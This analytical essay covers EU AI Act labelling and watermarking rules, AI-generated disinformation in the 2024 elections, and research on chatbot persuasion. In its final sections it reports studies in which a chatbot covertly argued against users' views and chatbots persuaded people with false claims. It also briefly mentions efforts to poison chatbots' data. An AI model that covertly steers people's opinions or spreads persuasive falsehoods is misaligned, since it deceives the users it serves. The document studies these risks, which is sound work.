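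Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits, as they do under the nudification ban, and Jarovsky notes that somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms get the same treatment under the marking rule. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the exemptions differently.

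Companies had little time to prepare. The Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 and the final guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before Article 50 began to apply on 2 August. Lawmakers gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but delayed nothing else in the article. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

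### The code's signatories and Claude's text watermark

The code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the authorities that its own methods are good enough. Providers who sign commit to several layers of marking. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the first as digitally signed metadata, and another is an imperceptible watermark. Using both makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. A screenshot, for example, removes the metadata but usually leaves the watermark in place.

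About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include all three companies whose plans Heikkilä had welcomed, as well as Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators. Many signatories are advertising agencies, consultancies and local news sites, so the names are more informative than the total. Three important makers of image generators are missing from the list: Midjourney; Stability AI, whose model produced Heikkilä's Lensa portraits; and xAI, the developer of Grok.

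Their absence doesn't mean they are breaking the law. Reed Smith reports that many businesses hesitate to sign because parts of the code go well beyond the wording of Article 50, including the requirements for testing and for contracts that forbid customers from removing labels. The firm thinks that signing and then falling short is worse than not signing.

Heikkilä wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to label AI-generated text. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would watermark their writing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

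A language model writes one word at a time, choosing among likely candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" would work, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

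The check needs a fair amount of text. In a simplified version, the key would determine which of two equally good words to use, and a person writing without it would match it half the time. Three matches in a row would then happen by chance once in eight attempts, but 20 in a row only about once in a million. The method also has few word choices to use where only one answer is right, as in arithmetic and much computer code.

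Even a clear result shows only that Claude was probably involved. If a student writes an essay in Finnish and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry the watermark, although the ideas are hers. If someone replaces every word of Claude's text, the watermark disappears. Software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that the watermark will catch few people who were not already at risk of being caught, because other software can often recognise AI writing from its style.

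Anthropic says it is adding its text watermark to comply with the AI Act, and will apply it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. This is good evidence for Heikkilä's view that binding rules achieve things that promises don't. The effect is still uneven, since OpenAI had so far concentrated on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

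Voluntary work also deserves some of the credit. Google released SynthID three years before the law required anything of the kind. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) reports partnerships with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and the voice company ElevenLabs, among others. A shared method helps because a viewer is unlikely to check one picture with a dozen detectors.

### What the rules do for victims

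Heikkilä had asked for watermarks in all AI-generated content, "even by smaller startups", and the law now requires something close to that. It covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. It also adds the enforcement she found missing in voluntary schemes, since an authority can investigate and fine a company that quietly drops its marks. For someone trying to tell whether a video of a minister is real, this is a clear improvement on the industry's 2024 promises.

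Labelling is much less useful to the woman in a sexual deepfake. Bruna Santos and Jacobo Castellanos work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people deal with manipulated media. In *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (2026), published the day after the rules took effect, they welcomed the code's provisions on watermarks, detection tools and labels that disabled people can use. But they warned that "a label is not the same as protection", and that disclosure does little for the targets of nonconsensual intimate imagery. Those people have to turn to the Digital Services Act and the EU's directive on violence against women.

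They are right, though the problem is mostly a limit of labels in general rather than a defect of Article 50. A hidden mark might help a woman prove to an employer or the police that a picture is fake, but only if her abuser used a tool that adds one. A nudification site that ignores the EU's ban on such tools is unlikely to add watermarks.

Santos and Castellanos consider the exemption for personal use the most consequential, because it covers the private deepfakes that go viral and cause so much harm. The exemption has some merit, since authorities could hardly check every joke people make about their friends, and someone trying to humiliate a classmate would not add an honest label anyway.

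The exemption also doesn't remove the provider's duty. If a teenager makes a deepfake with a well-known chatbot, he doesn't have to label it, but the chatbot's developer still has to mark it. However, other people will see a warning only if the platform where he posts the picture looks for the mark and displays a label, which the AI Act encourages but does not require. Requiring large platforms to read the marks and show users the result would close more of this gap than requiring every private person to label deepfakes.

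Open models are harder to deal with. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems even when their developers release them as open source, so a company that builds an app on an open model must mark the app's output. It does not apply to a developer who publishes only the model, and the Commission can only encourage that developer to build marking in. Santos and Castellanos object that people can remove a model's built-in marking once they have downloaded it. A requirement to build marking in would still affect people who use the model unmodified, which is the kind of friction Ajder had in mind. It would not stop the people Leufer describes, who look for a tool that leaves no mark.

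## AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held elections in 2024. Heikkilä wrote one of the four predictions in MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI in 2024* (2024), published on 4 January, which was that "AI-generated election disinformation will be everywhere". Two presidential candidates in Argentina had already attacked their opponents with AI-generated images and videos, and deepfakes of a liberal party leader threatening to raise the price of beer had spread rapidly during Slovakia's election campaign. Heikkilä acknowledged that it was hard to say how much such fakes had influenced results, but she still expected "a huge problem" because making a deepfake no longer took much skill, watermarks were mostly voluntary and platforms were slow to remove falsehoods.

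Some politicians were more alarmed. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler's analysis for the Munich Security Conference (2024). In *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*, Carter cites a survey in which 87.4 percent of people in the UK feared that deepfakes would affect the election result.

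### The Biden robocalls and the companies' accord

Less than three weeks after Heikkilä's forecast, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received automated calls that used an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the Democratic presidential primary.

That February, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that its existing limits on calls with artificial voices also covered AI-cloned voices. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Carr and Köhler thought the fines and criminal charges might deter imitators, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant in 2025.

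Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the calls showed anything new about AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they point out that the calls played a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made. The trick also worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them in person to ask them not to vote, and nobody knows how many did.

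In February 2024, major technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in elections. They promised to limit the election material their tools could produce and to label or watermark AI content. Carr and Köhler, analysts for the conference, call the early efforts "somewhat piecemeal" but think they probably made effective fakes harder to create. They are not neutral judges, because the conference hosted the signing, and they offer no way to separate the accord's effect from other reasons why fakes were scarce. The accord was as unenforceable as the labelling plans Heikkilä welcomed that month.

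### The Turing Institute study

By September, Heikkilä was reporting that the fears had not come true. She wrote two pieces that month about a study by Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The first, "AI-generated content doesn't seem to have swayed recent European elections", appeared in MIT Technology Review on 18 September.

Stockwell gathered public reports and news articles about the misuse of AI around the UK general election, the French parliamentary election and the European Parliament election. Heikkilä gives the period as May to August 2024, while the engineering institution IET (2024) gives it as June and July, but both include all three votes. Stockwell found 16 cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the UK election, and 11 in the other two combined.

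The British deepfakes included both malicious and mocking clips. The BBC's *Labour's Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* describes a group of users who made and promoted fake clips of candidates, including Streeting and the Reform UK leader, Nigel Farage. Some clips were obviously absurd. Others made politicians appear to say damaging things about the war in Gaza, and members of the group posted comments underneath to make the clips seem genuine. Most of the viral fakes came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024).

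Foreign operations were often clumsy. In one, known as CopyCop, people linked to a Russian disinformation network used chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a new slant. They left some of the chatbot instructions in the published articles. The articles attracted few readers, although Russian influencers passed some of them on to tens of thousands of people.

Stockwell told Heikkilä that the fakes had changed few minds because most people who encountered them already agreed with the message. For example, someone who thought immigration was too high might enjoy and share a fake picture about it, but she had already decided how to vote. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, he gave Parliament a second reason, which was that there was little AI disinformation compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers.

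The second reason has better support. A researcher can look up the earlier posts of people who share a fake or comment on it, but these people are likely to be the most committed partisans. An undecided voter who watches the same clip, believes it and says nothing leaves no public trace. Stockwell's explanation is plausible for the people he could observe, but they may not resemble the rest of the audience.

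### Why viral cases cannot be converted into votes

Even identifying the cases is difficult. UK Election Analysis' *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’* notes that some supposed deepfakes of Streeting were recordings of human impressionists. Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar error in a database of AI election content, which included a video featuring a hired actor. Counts based on news reports can also miss fakes that circulate in private chats or in local contests that few journalists follow.

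Even a complete list of viral fakes would not show their effect on votes. If a million people saw a fake and one in a thousand changed their vote because of it, a thousand votes would change. Spread evenly across the UK's 650 constituencies, that is fewer than two votes in each, which would almost certainly not change any result. In a single close constituency, a thousand votes could decide who wins. Streeting kept his seat in 2024 by 528 votes. There is no evidence that the fake clips lost him votes, but a national count of viral cases could not have detected such an effect.

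To measure a fake's effect on an election, researchers would need to know who saw it and how similar people who had not seen it voted. Without that information, they can only compare results with opinion polls. Carr and Köhler found no clear sign in such comparisons that AI had swung an election, but polls often miss by several points, and a much smaller shift can change a close result. In Slovakia's 2023 election, for example, a fake recording of the leader of Progressive Slovakia discussing how to rig the vote appeared days before the party unexpectedly lost, and nobody can say whether the recording contributed.

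Samuel Woolley, a disinformation researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Heikkilä that it was too early for firm conclusions, partly because researchers lacked data and partly because AI might affect how people take part in politics in ways that are harder to track. That November, Stockwell's own team found viral AI disinformation in the US election but also lacked enough data to establish an effect on the result, according to ECCI's *Cyber security ـ AI impacted EU elections* (2024), and called for academics and civil society groups to get access to data on harmful campaigns.

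The study therefore supports the headline's claim that AI-generated content "doesn't seem to have swayed" the elections, but not a claim that the fakes had no effect. It is better evidence against Heikkilä's January forecast that AI disinformation would be "everywhere", since a researcher looking specifically for it found only 27 viral cases across three major elections. MIT Technology Review admitted in January 2025 that this prediction was wrong.

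### Harassment, undisclosed AI content and the liar's dividend

Despite the result, Heikkilä still saw cause for worry in harms that don't depend on changing votes, beginning with harassment. The Strategist reports that the people shown in British fakes suffered spikes in online abuse.

Women in politics also faced sexual deepfakes. Several of the British politicians depicted said the material had distressed them or made them feel sick. Stockwell warned of a "chilling" effect if women decide not to stand for office because of it. His study could not have measured this risk, since women who never become candidates don't appear in news reports about candidates. The harm to women already in politics is much better established. The number of viral cases is a poor measure of that harm, because a sexual deepfake can intimidate a woman even if only her colleagues or family see it.

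Heikkilä was also concerned about politicians who use AI without saying so, as candidates in France had done when they shared AI-generated content with anti-immigration messages. Felix Simon, a researcher who studies AI and news, told her that this could be a greater risk to the political process than the public's use of AI or networks of automated accounts. His argument is reasonable because politicians, unlike anonymous trolls, already have an audience that trusts them.

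In August 2024, Donald Trump shared images suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him and that her fans supported him. Some were AI-generated, but two were genuine photographs of a Trump supporter who was also a Swift fan. Mixing real and fake images made it harder for viewers to tell what had happened.

Other candidates used AI more openly. In India and Pakistan, campaigns used it to deliver speeches in languages the candidates didn't speak or to speak for a jailed politician. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the Indonesian presidency with the help of a cuddly cartoon avatar. The avatar may have made voters think more kindly of him, but it was obviously artificial, so a label would have added little.

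Disclosure is a sensible response to the French case, and the EU now requires labels on many deepfakes. British law is weaker. Online campaign material must show who is behind it, but Stockwell told Parliament that digital alterations need not be disclosed. He proposed requiring a provenance record that shows who edited an advertisement and how.

The remaining harm is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Heikkilä had discussed it in her Synthesia article in April. Carr and Köhler give the example of an Indian candidate who said that a recording of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic.

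The same doubt can hurt honest people. During the British election, social media users thought a Reform UK candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited and decided that he did not exist. He was real, and he received abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI for creating the conditions for such rumours. His criticism applies to forecasts like Heikkilä's that it would become "harder than ever to recognize what is real online". Warnings can help people avoid deception, but they also make it easier for a politician to call an inconvenient recording fake.

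Survey evidence suggests a modest loss of trust. *Generative AI Generating Concerns* (Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,929 people in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland three times around the European elections. People who reported seeing more AI-generated disinformation tended to rate the elections as less fair and be less satisfied with EU democracy. Those who reported seeing more AI content in general tended to be more positive on both measures. The survey relies on what people believed they had seen, and people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect a fake. The results fit Heikkilä's concern about confidence but cannot prove that AI caused the distrust.

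### What researchers found after September 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan went further than Stockwell in playing down AI's role. They examined all 78 cases from 2024 in a WIRED database and found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. These included parody, campaigning that openly used AI, and chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that someone without AI could have produced similar material for a few hundred dollars at most.

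They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made without AI by methods such as slowing down a video or cutting a word out of a speech, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the US election. From this they conclude that demand matters more than supply, because people look for material that confirms what they believe and a crude fake is good enough. Making fakes easier to produce therefore does not create a new audience for them.

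This is a good argument against Heikkilä's January reasoning, which moved quickly from the ease of making deepfakes to the trouble they would cause. Simon and Sacha Altay have similarly argued that researchers and the media overestimated the threat, since changing many people's votes is difficult however cheap the material becomes. But Kapoor and Narayanan were testing their own prediction that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, and they judged intentions and costs themselves. Their database, like Stockwell's, also depends on known cases. They explicitly leave aside nonconsensual images and the liar's dividend, which they call real dangers, so their review does not contradict Heikkilä on either.

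AI tools and some of the fakes have improved since then. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, describes more sophisticated disinformation in that year's elections, attempts to reduce turnout, and attempts to plant false information in the data that chatbots draw on. After the Dutch election of October 2025, researchers reported relatively little AI content but found that some deepfake posts received 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). They still considered the election fundamentally fair. The engagement figure describes some of the most successful fakes, not typical ones, and it includes comments mocking the posts.

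By 2026, many more voters were seeing AI content, or at least thought they were. In a poll for the think tank Demos just before the UK's local and devolved elections in May, 30 percent of voters said they had recently seen a deepfake or other AI-generated material about a candidate or politician, Cooke (2026) reports in The Independent. That figure covers harmless AI pictures as well as deceptive ones, and people often misjudge what is AI-generated, so it isn't comparable with Stockwell's 16 cases. Still, the poll suggests that Heikkilä's "everywhere" was partly premature, at least as a description of how common AI content would become.

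### Persuasion by chatbots

A deepfake gives people false evidence, while a chatbot can try to change their minds through argument, with claims that may all be true. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because a chatbot can also argue with false claims.

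*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and people change opinions in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from.

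The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conversations had lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from an undecided voter.

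Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21.

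Many users may have encountered few of the covert chatbot's arguments, because it had to wait for an opening and people seldom ask a chatbot about a particular economic policy. The gap therefore doesn't show that covert arguments are inherently weak. But the constraint is realistic, since a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a political debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That is a fair reading for one policy over eight weeks, although a company that controlled a very popular chatbot could exert the same small influence on millions of people at once.

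Evidence from real campaigns is still scarce. Two weeks after the November 2026 US midterms, Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that he could find no sign outside experiments of the persuasive power AI had shown in the lab. He argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to such a tool, its effects should be visible. Large effects probably would be, but small ones could go unnoticed for the same reason that Stockwell could not rule out that deepfakes changed a few thousand votes.

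These experiments do not affect Heikkilä's main conclusion about the 2024 elections, because they tested conversations and she was writing about fake images, videos and recordings. They do complicate the explanation she took from Stockwell, that the fakes failed because their audience already agreed with them. Hackenburg and colleagues shifted the views of many people who disagreed, at least for a while, once they had agreed to a long conversation, so getting people to listen may be a greater obstacle than their disagreement.

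The experiments also do not test what Heikkilä wrote about harassment, sexual deepfakes or the liar's dividend. Researchers could learn more about harassment and sexual deepfakes by asking women who considered standing for office why they decided for or against it. To study the liar's dividend, they would need to find out whether voters believe politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as fake.
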